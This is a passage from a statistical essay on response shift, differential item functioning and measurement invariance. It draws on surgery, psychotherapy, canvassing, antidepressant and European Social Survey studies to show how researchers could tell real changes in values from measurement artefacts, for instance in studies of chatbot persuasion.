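| Limits on daily roles from emotional problems | +0.26 | none found | +0.26 |
| Vitality | −0.31 | none found | −0.31 |
| Fatigue | −0.32 | none found | −0.32 |

The general health scale comes closest to the original puzzle, because patients rated their general health almost exactly as they had before surgery. A researcher who used only this scale would have reported no change. Before surgery the scale reflected fitness. Afterwards it also reflected mental health, so its loading on mental health went from zero to positive. In the decomposition of change, this new loading is multiplied by average mental health after surgery, which had risen. The result is 0.14, which almost cancels the true change of −0.15.

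Social functioning ratings changed for a different reason. They reflect both physical and mental health, and the effects of worse physical health and better mental health roughly cancelled out. But social functioning loaded more heavily on physical health after the operation, and because physical health had declined, the larger loading lowered the ratings by 0.10.

The intercepts changed for the scales measuring pain and limits on daily roles. Patients gave better ratings on these scales than their physical health, as measured by the other scales, would predict. The observed scores understated the true decline on each scale by about 40 per cent.

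Response shift had a smaller effect on the estimated changes in the traits themselves. Physical health fell by 0.72 with the shifts in the model and would have appeared to fall by 0.59 without them. If changes are normally distributed, the first figure would mean that about 23 per cent of patients improved, and the second about 28 per cent. Mental health rose by 0.48 with the shifts, compared with 0.45 without them, and fitness fell by 0.37. Verdam and colleagues call the impact of response shift small, which is fair, since ignoring it would not have reversed the conclusion about physical health.

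These results offer some support to both explanations of the puzzle. Shifts hid part of a physical decline, as Breetvelt and Van Dam had suspected. But mental health improved, and the analysis found no shift in the two scales that reflected only mental health. Some of that improvement may be relief, because people waiting for a cancer operation are likely to feel unusually bad. The study had no healthy comparison group, so it couldn't directly test why patients and healthy people give similar ratings.

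The intercept for pain could have moved because patients got used to pain and began to rate the same pain as milder. They may also have been taking painkillers, and so really were in less pain than their physical health would suggest. Verdam and colleagues raise the possibility of painkillers in their 2021 guide and point out that only the first explanation is recalibration in Sprangers and Schwartz's sense. The second is a real change that affects one scale more than the others.

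The shifts detected also depend on the model. In 2005, Oort, Visser and Sprangers found five in these patients. The later estimates, which show four, come from a model that also included a retrospective pretest. *Response shift detection through then-test and structural equation modelling* (2012) reports that the retrospective method and Oort's method gave broadly similar results for the 170 patients, with some differences in the size and direction of change. But on four of the nine scales, patients had not used the same standard for their retrospective and current ratings.

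Finally, Oort's method detects a shift only if most people shift, and in the same direction. Opposite shifts can cancel out in the average.

### Disagreement about the labels

Some researchers label changed intercepts and loadings differently from Oort. Gandhi, Ried and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of response shift using two structural equation modeling techniques*, compared Oort's procedure with Neal Schmitt's, using a year of data from people with high blood pressure and coronary artery disease. Both procedures indicated recalibration only in physical functioning, although they define recalibration by different parameters. Oort's procedure estimated the effect at −0.12. Gandhi and colleagues caution that the method or the sample may influence which type of shift a study finds.

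A deeper disagreement is about the direction of causation in the model. Oort treats quality of life as an underlying cause of patients' answers. But it could also be seen as made up of the things the items measure, since losing the ability to walk lowers a person's quality of life and not the other way round. Psychometricians call items that work this way formative indicators. According to *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, reprioritisation would then be a change in the weights of the parts, and no parameter would represent recalibration.

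Such weights are closer to what people usually mean by priorities. A loading in Oort's model only shows how closely the answers to an item follow the trait across people. After an operation that leaves some patients weak, whether patients can go out and see friends may depend on their physical health. The loading of social functioning on physical health would then rise even if everyone cared about friends as much as before. So the "reprioritisation" in the surgery data is not, by itself, good evidence that the patients' priorities changed.

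Vanier and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation as possible causes of response shift rather than kinds of it. A researcher who detects a shift then needs further evidence to say which of them caused it. This is a more cautious way to read an analysis like Oort's because it separates detecting a shift from explaining it.

### How often the shifts matter in trials

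Researchers could mostly ignore response shift if it usually made little difference. Psychological treatments are a demanding test of this, because therapists often try to change how patients interpret events. In *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) reanalysed four published trials that had found their treatments effective. Two tested an online therapy for insomnia, one tested group therapy to help cancer survivors find meaning in their lives, and one tested an online therapy for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression.

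Signs of response shift appeared in the treated groups in every dataset. They also appeared in some of the control groups, where the researchers had not expected them, but they were weaker there or went in the opposite direction. Accounting for response shift changed the trial results only marginally, although the researchers had expected it to alter the estimated benefit of treatment.

The control groups show why an analyst who finds a shift among people who used a new treatment or technology can't assume that it caused the shift unless she has looked for the same shift in people who did not use it. Earlier studies of psychological treatment had no such comparison, and their results differed. In one, recalibration had made a therapy for depressed students look more effective than it was, while in another, on psychiatric outpatients, the shifts did not affect the assessment of the treatment.

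The reanalysis could easily have missed modest shifts, because the combined insomnia data included 77 treated people and 86 controls, and the trial with cancer survivors included 45 and 44. Verdam and colleagues also left out people who had attended too few sessions. This makes sense for a study of what a treatment does to those who complete it, but people who finish therapy may differ from those who give up, so excluding those who give up weakens the protection that random assignment provides.

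Schwartz, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to the elephant in the room*, reached a very different conclusion. They searched the medical literature from 1968 to 2021 and found 25 papers on randomised trials that examined response shift. They set aside eight, including five that relied only on the retrospective pretest, a method they consider obsolete. Of the remaining 17, ten had adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect if there was one. Accounting for response shift made the treatment look significantly better in seven of these ten and worse in none. In the seven papers without adequate power, it made the treatment look better in one, worse in one and no different in five.

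One of the trials tested motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, with people who drank heavily. According to the review, their standards changed and they became more honest about risky drinking. Simply comparing their answers would then understate the benefit, much as it made Howard's workshop participants seem to become more dogmatic.

The seven-out-of-ten result doesn't show that response shift matters in 70 per cent of trials. The seven papers describe only six trials. Most of the 17 papers were secondary analyses, which researchers may be more likely to write up when they find an effect. "Adequate" power meant an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large effect. Studies that can reliably detect only large effects tend to overestimate the effects they find, and response shifts are rarely large. *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures* (Sprangers, Sajobi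 and colleagues, 2021) reports preliminary findings from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which average effects were often small and varied between outcomes and methods. The review's first author also helped create the theory, so confirmation from other researchers would be useful.

Low statistical power weakens the reassuring results too. Schwartz and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that structural equation models need 200 people per group or occasion. By that standard, the surgery study was somewhat too small and the reanalysis of therapy trials was far too small. A reasonable reading is that response shifts are common and usually too small to overturn a result, but occasionally hide or exaggerate a good part of an effect. Researchers couldn't use these studies to predict whether a shift will hide or exaggerate an effect.

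The review also groups changes in what people want with corrections to faulty measurements. Two of the seven papers concern advance care planning, in which people think through the medical care they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. The response shift in these papers was a change in priorities and preferences. This counted as a benefit, and the review describes it as consistent with the goals of the programmes.

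### Measurement error or real change

In 2010 Peter Ubel, a physician and behavioural scientist, and two colleagues argued that the term "response shift" lumps measurement errors, such as recalibration, together with real causes of a better or worse life, such as adaptation. They proposed dropping the term and speaking of recalibration and adaptation instead.

They gave two hypothetical cases. In one, a woman rates the pain of a leg wound lower after she has had kidney stones, though the pain itself hasn't changed. In the other, a man becomes paraplegic in an accident, and over time he rates his quality of life higher. He now thinks about what he can do instead of what he can't, and spirituality has become important to him. In Ubel's view, the man's life really has become better, and it would be a mistake to treat his higher rating as a distortion.

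Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz answered that they did not doubt the man's improvement. They said it was not "true change" in the strict psychometric sense, which requires the thing being measured to stay the same. After the accident, he meant something else by quality of life, so the questionnaire measured something else. They also said the two categories can overlap. A man who is anxious about his prostate cancer may meet others at the clinic who are much sicker. He then judges his own state by a different standard, and the comparison also makes him feel better.

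Others wanted to keep the term for practical reasons. Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, saw no advantage in dropping a well-known name and recommended designing studies that reduce response shift or account for it. Eton (2010), in *Why we need response shift*, agreed that researchers often used the term as a catch-all for findings they couldn't explain, but did not think abandoning it would help. In their rejoinder, *Why should changing the bathwater have to harm the baby?*, Ubel and Smith (2010) noted how much the two sides agreed about the confusion.

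Eleven years later, Sprangers and colleagues conceded that Ubel "did have a point" about the confusion. Ubel had also written in his article that some scholars had made their reputations by spreading the concept, and they admitted that this had stung, "probably because it was true". When they set up a group of 26 researchers to review the field, they included people who had never worked on response shift, partly to counter their own attachment to it.

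Oort, Visser and Sprangers had in fact offered a way to separate the two meanings in 2009, a year before the dispute. Let X be a person's answers, A the trait, and V the time of measurement or anything that changes with it. Measurement is unbiased if

f(X | A, V) = f(X | A)

This is the condition of measurement invariance: once we know the trait, the time of measurement tells us nothing more about the answers. The woman with the leg wound breaks this rule. The second definition concerns the causes of the trait. Let E be its recognised causes, such as the state of someone's health. These explain the trait fully if

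f(A | E, V) = f(A | E)

The paraplegic man's case breaks this second rule. His quality of life is higher than his physical condition would predict, and the way he has adapted explains the difference. Someone who accepts these definitions can say that the woman's answers changed and that the man himself changed, whatever name they use for both.

The distinction is hard to apply in practice because the man's new priorities may also change how he answers the items, so he can break both rules at once. Oort's procedure also has no separate parameter for a change that is good for the person. If the man's case appears in the loadings, an analyst who removes every response shift to isolate true change will also remove his new priorities.

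### When priorities are what the study is about

Removing them is defensible if the question is what an illness did to somebody's health. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient rates both her physical state and her social life 6 out of 10. In rating her life overall, she weights her physical state at 0.7 and her social life at 0.3, which gives 6. After an illness, her physical state falls to 3 and her social life rises to 7. With the old weights, her overall rating would be 4.2. But the illness has also changed what matters to her, and she now weights her physical state at 0.3 and her social life at 0.7, which gives 5.8.

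Her doctor sees a rating that has barely moved. To learn how much the illness harmed her, judged by her earlier priorities, he needs the figure of 4.2, and the new weights make that harm hard to see. Someone who studies values would consider the new weights the main result. Her social life now counts for more than twice as much as before, a change that hardly shows in the overall rating.

Values questionnaires partly avoid this problem because respondents rate importance directly. If people come to care less about achievement and more about helping others, the average of the first trait falls and the average of the second rises. Health researchers might call this reprioritisation, but in a model of values it is true change, and Oort's procedure would classify it that way.

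The same difficulty can arise within a single value. Imagine a questionnaire that measures how much people value achievement, with items about being successful, ambitious, capable and admired. After some months of using a chatbot, everyone rates being admired half a point lower and the other three items as before. Because the fall is the same for everyone, the loadings do not change. The analyst will find that one intercept has dropped and, under Oort's scheme, call this recalibration, a change in how people use the scale. But the users may actually care less about being admired, in which case a real change in one item has been mistaken for a change of standard, as in the painkiller example.

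A changed loading would require a more complicated shift, such as people who care a great deal about achievement starting to rate admiration higher while those who care little about achievement start to rate it lower. That might be an interesting change in what achievement means to people, but it isn't what most of us mean when we say somebody's priorities have changed.

A researcher who treats every failure of invariance as a defect in the questionnaire could therefore throw away the effect she was looking for. If she dropped the item about admiration, the scores would be comparable but would show no change. It would be better to report the shift in that item and try to explain it. Verdam and colleagues suggest adding measures of possible explanations to the model, such as questions about how people arrived at their answers. If users say they now compare themselves with celebrities instead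 of colleagues, recalibration becomes more plausible.

Asking people to rank the items or choose between them could also help. Someone who has only become stricter with the whole scale will lower all her ratings but keep them in the same order. If she used to rank being admired above being capable and now ranks it below, stricter use of the scale can't be the reason. She may still have come to understand one of the words differently, or have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

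## A canvassing experiment checked for effects on single questions

Surgery changes people's health as well as their answers about it. Door-to-door canvassing, in which a stranger talks with someone for ten minutes about a political issue, is a closer precedent for a persuasive chatbot. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three randomised experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters. Other researchers later used data from the first experiment, which concerned attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, to check whether the questions worked the same way for people who had the conversation and people who did not.

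### The experiment

In 2018, Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 registered voters to an online survey, which they presented as the first in a series and did not connect with any canvassing. They then randomly assigned the 7,870 respondents to three conditions by household.

In the full conversation, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, listened without judging it, and told a story about an immigrant they knew or about being an immigrant themselves. The canvasser also asked the voter to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion, and then corrected common misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies. The abbreviated conversation kept the corrections and arguments but left out the stories. The placebo was a one-minute conversation about something else, which let the researchers compare the groups using only people who had come to the door.

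Canvassers reached 2,374 people. Of these, 1,578 answered a survey that began four days later, and 1,384 answered another survey three to six months later. The surveys had thirteen items on immigrants, of which six were about policy and seven about prejudice. The table shows the effect of the full conversation compared with the placebo, in standard deviations.

| | One week | One month | Three to six months |
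|---|---|---|---|
| Support for inclusive policies | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Reduction in prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

These effects are small, and the last one for prejudice narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of the policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent. The abbreviated conversation had an overall effect of 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

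Two findings suggest that voters were not simply giving the answers the canvassers wanted. People who had the abbreviated conversation also knew what the canvassers wanted, but their answers hardly moved. Kalla and Broockman also read the comments that people left on the surveys and questioned the canvassers afterwards, and found no sign that anyone had connected the surveys to the canvassing. Telling a stranger a personal story may make voters more eager to please than only hearing arguments does, but it is hard to see why this would affect their answers to an apparently unrelated survey four months later.

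Disguising the survey does not prevent the conversation from changing how people understand a question. The canvassers had asked people for a story about compassion, and the effect was largest on the statement that undocumented immigrants "deserve compassion and should not live in daily fear of deportation". Some voters may have agreed because the word "compassion" reminded them of their story. This can't account for the whole result, because Kalla and Broockman left this statement out when they calculated the rise from 29 to 33 per cent, but it is still worth checking whether the conversation affected some answers directly.

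### The latent treatment effect and the exclusion restriction

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, set out what a researcher has to assume in order to read an experiment's answers as evidence about an underlying attitude. They imagine two trait levels for each person, one that she would have after the treatment and one that she would have without it. The difference is her latent treatment effect. Nobody can observe both levels for the same person, so researchers estimate the average effect:

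average latent treatment effect = average trait with treatment − average trait without treatment

The link between trait and answers is the usual measurement equation, with the intercepts removed by centring the answers. Fu and Green make five assumptions:

1. Every measure reflects the trait to some extent, so no loading is zero.
2. The researchers assign the treatment at random.
3. The treatment does not affect the errors of measurement. This is the exclusion restriction.
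4. The errors are unrelated to the trait levels that people would have with and without the treatment.
5. One person's treatment does not affect another person's trait, and the treatment is the same for everyone who receives it.

The canvassing experiment met the second assumption by design. The fifth is plausible because people in the same household were always in the same condition, and few others in the study would have talked to each other. The first is easy to check, and Fu and Green estimate that the underlying attitude accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in one of their two measures and 83 per cent in the other. Violating the fourth would usually distort the size of an effect, but if the exclusion restriction fails, researchers can find an effect on an attitude that has not changed.

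Random assignment doesn't prevent this, and Fu and Green describe several ways it could happen. The treatment may change how people interpret the questions. It may make them more likely to agree with any statement, which would affect agree-disagree items but not others. Or a measure may partly reflect a second trait that the treatment also changes. For example, an item about whether immigrants should become citizens after paying taxes might partly measure what people think about taxes.

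### Estimating the loadings in two ways

Fu and Green grouped five of the canvassing items into an index of attitudes to immigrants and three into an index of policy views. They set the loading of the attitude index to 1, so that the trait has the same units as that index, and estimated the loading of the policy index.

One way is to use the treatment. If the conversation affects answers only through the trait, its effect on each index equals the effect on the trait times the loading. Dividing one effect by the other cancels the trait:

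loading of policy index = effect on policy index / effect on attitude index

After adjusting for people's earlier answers, the full conversation raised the policy index by 0.689 and the attitude index by 0.418, which gives a loading of about 1.65.

The other way uses a third measure of the trait whose errors are unrelated to those of the first two:

loading of policy index = covariance of third measure with policy index / covariance of third measure with attitude index

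The answers people gave before the canvassing can serve as the third measure. Their covariances with the two indices are 19.78 and 12.78, so the loading is about 1.55.

The comparison is useful because the two estimates depend on different assumptions. If the conversation had directly pushed up answers about policy, the first ratio would be too high, but the second would stay much the same. Fu and Green tested this formally by comparing their model with one that has no latent trait and gives the conversations a separate effect on each index. Their simpler model fitted almost equally well (p = 0.980), so they had no reason to reject it. With it, they estimated an average latent effect of 0.431 for the full conversation and 0.090 for the abbreviated one, with standard errors of about 0.10.

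The p-value of 0.980 is less reassuring than it might seem, because the treatment effects are small and noisy, which makes their ratio imprecise. A rough calculation from the published covariances shows that the data are compatible with a direct effect on the policy index of anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5. The total estimated effect on that index was 0.69. The comparison would also miss a direct effect that raised both indices in proportion to their loadings.

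### Testing whether the groups share one measurement structure

Fu and Green also tested whether the indices worked the same way in all three conditions. They explain that a difference between the averages could be misleading if researchers measured distances in miles in the control group and in kilometres in the treatment group.

They fitted their model twice, as in a multi-group factor analysis. The first version required the loading and the error variances to be the same in all three groups, and the second let them differ. The second version has one extra loading and two extra error variances for each of two further groups, so the comparison has six degrees of freedom. It fitted somewhat better, but not significantly (p = 0.171). If the indices worked identically in every group, chance would produce a difference in fit at least this large about 17 per cent of the time.

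Fu and Green conclude that there may be some cause for concern but that the evidence is not decisive. They report that Stoetzer and colleagues, who had looked for DIF in the same data with a different model, also got an inconclusive result. An equivalence test would be needed to show that the measurement was the same in every group, and neither finding shows this.

The test also leaves out the intercepts, which a wish to please or a new standard would change. The earlier comparison of treatment effects gives evidence about the intercepts, but only when the two indices shift out of proportion to each other.

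One remedy Fu and Green suggest is to collect more measures. In a simulation, they had the treatment directly affect one measure slightly, and the resulting bias shrank as they added measures that it did not directly affect. This works when the problem is limited to a few measures. If a conversation makes people more inclined to agree with statements in general, adding more agree-disagree statements will not help.

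The two indices also can't isolate an effect on a single statement. The compassion item is one of three in the policy index, so the index would dilute any direct effect on that item.

### Matching people to test one item

Researchers developed DIF detection methods largely for exams, to check whether a question was unusually hard for one group of students compared with others of equal ability. Wallin and Huang (2026) note in their review of the field, *Differential Item Functioning*, that the same methods can compare people in different conditions of an experiment.

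The Mantel-Haenszel method is one of the oldest. The analyst adds up each person's answers to the other items and groups people with the same or similar totals. Within each group, she compares how treated and untreated people answered the item she is studying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one such group the answers to the compassion item are as follows:

| | Agree | Do not agree | Odds of agreeing |
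|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| Untreated | 45 | 55 | 0.82 |

The odds ratio is 1.50 divided by 0.82, or 1.83. Treated people are more likely to agree with this item than untreated people whose other answers are equally favourable to immigrants.

Odds ratios make it easier to combine groups. Among people whose other answers are more favourable, perhaps 80 of 100 treated and 69 of 100 untreated people agree. The gap is now 11 percentage points instead of 15, partly because fewer people are left to persuade, but the odds ratio is nearly the same, at 1.80. The method combines the groups with this formula:

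common odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of treated people who agree and do not agree, C and D are the same counts for untreated people, and N is the number of people in the group. For these two groups the result is 28.9 / 15.9, or 1.82.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam developer, converts the odds ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35. The sign only shows which group the item favours. An odds ratio of 1.83 has a size of 1.42 on this scale. ETS treats sizes below 1 as negligible and sizes of 1.5 or more as large, so this one would count as moderate, provided it is statistically significant. With only the 200 people in the first group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7, so the true difference could be negligible, moderate or large.

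These limits come from exams, and there is no particular reason to think they suit questions about attitudes. Wallin and Huang warn against applying them uncritically even to a different statistical method. The basic method also requires yes-or-no answers, so an analyst with a five-point scale has to merge points or use an extension of the method.

The method is also limited because it tests for a similar difference in every group. If a conversation made sympathetic people more likely to agree and hostile people less likely, these effects could cancel out. A logistic regression that predicts the answer from the total score, the treatment and their interaction can detect this pattern.

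Matching people on total score matches them only approximately on the trait, because the score contains error. If the treatment raised the trait a lot, treated people will tend to be somewhat higher on the trait than untreated people with the same score, so an item without DIF may seem to favour them. This should hardly matter in the canvassing experiment, because the effects were so small. Matching on answers from before the treatment would not solve the problem, because any change in attitude the treatment caused would then look like DIF.

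### When the matching items are affected too

The more serious problem is that the method measures each item against the others, which the treatment may also have affected. If a conversation directly raised the answers to most items, an item it had not affected would appear to have fallen.

Wallin and Huang give an example with five items. Treated people's answers to the first three are the same as untreated people's, while their answers to the fourth and fifth are higher by 0.6 and 0.8. (The units are logits, the natural logarithms of odds.) To say what happened to the trait, an analyst has to decide which items to trust:

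| Assumption | Change in trait | Items 1 to 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 are anchors | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Item 5 is the anchor | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Direct effects average zero | +0.28 | −0.28 | +0.32 | +0.52 |

The last row applies a rule from *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (Proust-Lima, Philipps and colleagues, 2021), which uses it in a model of depressive symptoms among kidney patients. In every row, the change in the trait plus the direct effect on an item predicts the same answers, so all three rows fit the data equally well. The treatment either did nothing to the trait or raised it by 0.8, depending on the anchor. Differences between items are the same in every row. Item 4 rose by 0.6 more than item 1, so the analyst can be sure that the two items responded differently, but can't tell which of them the treatment affected directly.

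In purification, the analyst tries to use the data to find the trustworthy items. She matches people on all the items, removes the item that differs most from the rest, and repeats this with the remaining items until none stands out. In this example, she would start from something like the bottom row and remove item 5. Item 4 would then stand out, and removing it would leave the three unaffected items.

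But suppose the treatment had directly raised three of the five items by 0.7 each and left the other two alone. The two unaffected items would differ most from the average, so she would remove them. The remaining three would all show the same increase, and she would wrongly conclude that the trait had risen by 0.7. Purification works only if the treatment has no direct effect on the remaining items, and she can't establish that by showing that they changed by the same amount.

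Choosing anchors in advance avoids relying on the majority of items. In the canvassing experiment, the compassion item would be a poor choice because it shares a word with the script. A statement about living in the same area as undocumented immigrants might be better. Anchors chosen this way can still be wrong. Using only a few gives an imprecise estimate of the trait, but a long list is more likely to include an item that the treatment affected.

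*Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (2024) proposes a check on an experiment's overall result. It compares an ordinary estimate of the treatment effect, which combines all the items, with one designed to resist the influence of items whose results differ from the rest. If the two estimates disagree, the reported effect depends too much on which items the researchers used. The check is useful for any average score, but the resistant estimate may still be wrong when the treatment affects most of the items.

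### Seventeen symptoms in the antidepressant trials

The reasons a treatment would affect one item more than another are often unclear in exams and attitude surveys, but can be easier to identify with a drug. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 24 randomised trials of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. The trials measured depression with the Hamilton scale, whose 17 items cover symptoms such as low mood, guilt, insomnia and loss of weight.

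The researchers used data from 5,313 patients who were still in treatment after six weeks. The drugs reduced total depression scores by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with a placebo. The researchers also fitted a model with a separate treatment effect for each item. The average effect was −0.204 logits, meaning the odds of a worse rating fell by about 18 per cent. But the effects on individual items had a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the average effect.

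From this spread they calculated a 95 per cent range for the effect on another, similar symptom if it were added to the scale. The range ran from −0.581, a much larger benefit than average, to +0.173, a moderate worsening. The standard error of the average effect also nearly doubled, from 0.027 to 0.052. The smaller standard error is appropriate for a claim about these 17 items, but a claim about depression in general needs the larger one, because researchers could have measured depression with other items.

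Much of the variation was between two groups of items. The effect averaged about −0.38 on the six items that make up a shorter scale, which psychiatrists designed to measure the severity of depression more purely, and −0.11 on the other eleven. The same drugs would therefore look considerably more effective in a trial that used only the short scale.

Side effects may explain part of the gap. SSRIs can cause insomnia, stomach complaints, loss of appetite and sexual problems, and the Hamilton scale has items on all of these. A drug might relieve a patient's depression and still worsen her ratings for sleep and appetite. The exclusion restriction rules out direct effects like this, where ratings change for a reason other than depression. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the opposite bias could favor antidepressants that make people sleepy and hungry. They excluded patients who dropped out,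 some because of side effects, so the direct effects may be larger among everyone who starts treatment.

### False differences between subgroups

Item-specific effects can also make a treatment seem to work better for some people than for others. Imagine a scale with one common symptom and one rare one, and a drug that cuts the odds of the common symptom to a third of their original value in every patient but has no effect on the rare one. The same reduction in the odds lowers the share of patients with the common symptom from 50 to 25 per cent among the mildly depressed, but only from 95 to 86 per cent among the severely depressed.

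The average number of symptoms falls by 0.25 in the mild group and by 0.09 in the severe group. The mild group lost more because the scale included a symptom that the drug could treat but that many severe patients were almost certain to keep. If the drug had also treated the rare symptom, where severe patients had the most room to improve, the two groups would have benefited by similar amounts. A researcher who looked only at the totals might instead conclude that the drug works better on mild depression.

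Gilbert and colleagues tested this in simulations where the treatment worked equally well at every level of severity. When the treatment's effects on individual items were related to how common the symptoms were, a model with a single treatment effect falsely indicated that its effect depended on severity. The error grew as the relation got stronger and disappeared in a model with a separate effect for each item.

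In the real trials, the drugs did have larger effects on the more common symptoms, with a correlation of about −0.5 (negative because a beneficial effect is a negative number). But allowing for item effects only moved the estimated influence of severity from −0.015 to −0.024, and neither figure was statistically significant. The false subgroup difference has been shown to be possible, but it did not cause trouble here. It could matter more in studies of persuasion, where researchers often ask whether moderates or people with strong views are easier to influence. If a chatbot mainly affects answers to mild statements, which people with strong views already accept or reject almost unanimously, moderates will seem more persuadable.

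### Artefact or narrow change

A patient whose medication keeps her awake really has changed, but it would be a mistake to count her sleeplessness as a change in depression. An effect on a single question can therefore be a real result for one claim and an artefact for another.

The compassion item is harder to interpret. Some voters may have responded to a familiar word, while others may have come to believe that immigrants deserve compassion but still opposed letting them become citizens. The second would be a real change of attitude, but a much narrower one than becoming less prejudiced. The odds ratio would be the same in both cases. Wallin and Huang suggest looking for the reason by reviewing the item's content and interviewing people about how they understood it.

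Asking about the same thing in different words would also help. A survey could include a statement that it is wrong for families to live in fear of being separated, without using the word "compassion". If agreement with this statement rose too, a narrow attitude probably changed. If agreement rose only for the statement containing the canvasser's word, the wording is the more likely explanation. Asking again months later gives further evidence, since people are likely to forget one word from a ten-minute conversation. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot experiment in which one kind of moral rating changed and another did not.

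Removing a flagged item discards information, as in the earlier example about being admired. Without its sleep items, the Hamilton scale would isolate the drugs' effect on mood better but give a less complete account of how patients are doing. An analyst can instead keep the item and let its parameters differ between groups, so that it no longer influences the comparison of the trait, and report the effect on that item separately.

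It is best to decide which items are suspect before seeing the results. If the tests are independent, with thirteen items and the usual 5 per cent threshold there is roughly an even chance that at least one item will look affected when none is, and it is easy to think of a reason afterwards. Chatbot researchers have an advantage because they can keep full transcripts. Before anyone analyses the answers, they can search the transcripts for the words and examples in the questionnaire and choose as anchors the items that never came up.

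## Two decades of values questions in the European Social Survey

A canvassing experiment can show how a ten-minute conversation affects the people who have it. But if AI changes values, much of the change may happen over years and across whole countries, outside any experiment. One way to look for it is to use national surveys that repeat the same questions. Since 2002, the European Social Survey (ESS) has asked representative samples in 20 or more countries about their values roughly every two years. Each round interviews new people, so the survey tracks changes in populations, not individuals.

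The answers could show that AI is changing values only if the questions measured values the same way throughout and researchers could separate AI's influence from everything else that happened in those years.

### The circle of values and the 21 portraits

The questions come from Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. Its central claim is that acting on one value makes it easier to act on some others and harder to act on the rest. Someone who keeps her family's customs, for example, will rarely upset her relatives, but she may find it harder to go her own way. Schwartz therefore arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The order is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, universalism, and then self-direction again.

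The values also form four higher-order groups. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

| Higher-order group | Basic values | Part of one item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | "He looks for adventures and likes to take risks." |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | "He believes that people should do what they're told." |
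| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | "Being very successful is important to him." |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | "It's very important to him to help the people around him." |

These items belong to the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the ESS used in its first eleven rounds. Each item describes a person of the respondent's own sex in two sentences. Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Each value has two items, except universalism, which has three because it is so broad.

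The questionnaire is short enough to suit a long survey, but it leaves little room for checking. One power item describes a man who wants respect and wants people to do what he says. If fewer people identify with him in 2024 than in 2002, they may have lost interest in being respected, in being obeyed or in both. If an analyst finds that one item in a two-item scale is faulty, they cannot establish partial invariance, which requires at least two items that work the same way.

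### Two years apart and two decades apart

Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, tested the questionnaire on data from 25 countries in the second round (2004–05). The analysis could not separate all ten values in any country. Answers about some values were so closely related that Davidov had to merge them, leaving between five and eight distinct values per country. The merged values were always neighbours on the circle, as the theory predicts. But a researcher who merges achievement with power can't tell whether one rose while the other fell.

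A model with seven values fitted 14 of the 25 countries. Requiring equal loadings across these 14 lowered the comparative fit index from 0.914 to 0.903, about the largest drop analysts usually accept. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it to 0.794, a drop roughly ten times as large. Researchers could therefore compare how values relate to age or politics in these countries, but they had no good basis for saying that Swedes care less about security than Poles do.

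Comparisons within a country went much better. Nineteen countries took part in both of the first two rounds, and in each of them a model with equal loadings and intercepts in both rounds fitted acceptably. Ten of the 19 models first needed adjustments, such as merging more values, which made the test easier to pass. Even so, the questions seem to have worked much the same way two years apart. Davidov could then compare 122 averages over time. Of these, 53 showed a statistically significant change, but on the six-point scale only 13 changed by more than 0.15 and only three by more than 0.2.

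The preprint *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers all eleven rounds of the survey from 2002 to 2024, with 374,565 respondents in 261 national samples. When the analysis ignored time, the theoretical model fitted the data, and countries were similar enough to compare covariances and patterns of average values. But only 17 of the 35 countries that had taken part more than once showed metric invariance (equal loadings) over time. The model's fit also worsened over the years, and the basic structure of values changed.

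By the usual rules, it is unsafe to compare average values between rounds for the other 18 countries. Metric invariance is not enough to justify the comparison for the 17 either, because comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

AI can explain little of this deterioration, because only the last of the eleven rounds came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The failures are not necessarily faults in the questionnaire. If security and tradition no longer go together as they did in 2002, Europeans' values may really have changed in a way that average scores don't capture. Reprioritisation and reconceptualisation posed the same difficulty in health research.

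### Approximate invariance and alignment

Exact tests require a loading or intercept to be identical in every group, which is hard to meet across 261 samples. In 2012, Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed a more lenient test called approximate invariance. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states in advance how plausible different values of a parameter are. She assumes that the differences between groups' intercepts follow a normal distribution around zero with a small variance, often 0.01 or 0.05, instead of fixing them at zero. If this model fits, she compares the trait averages.

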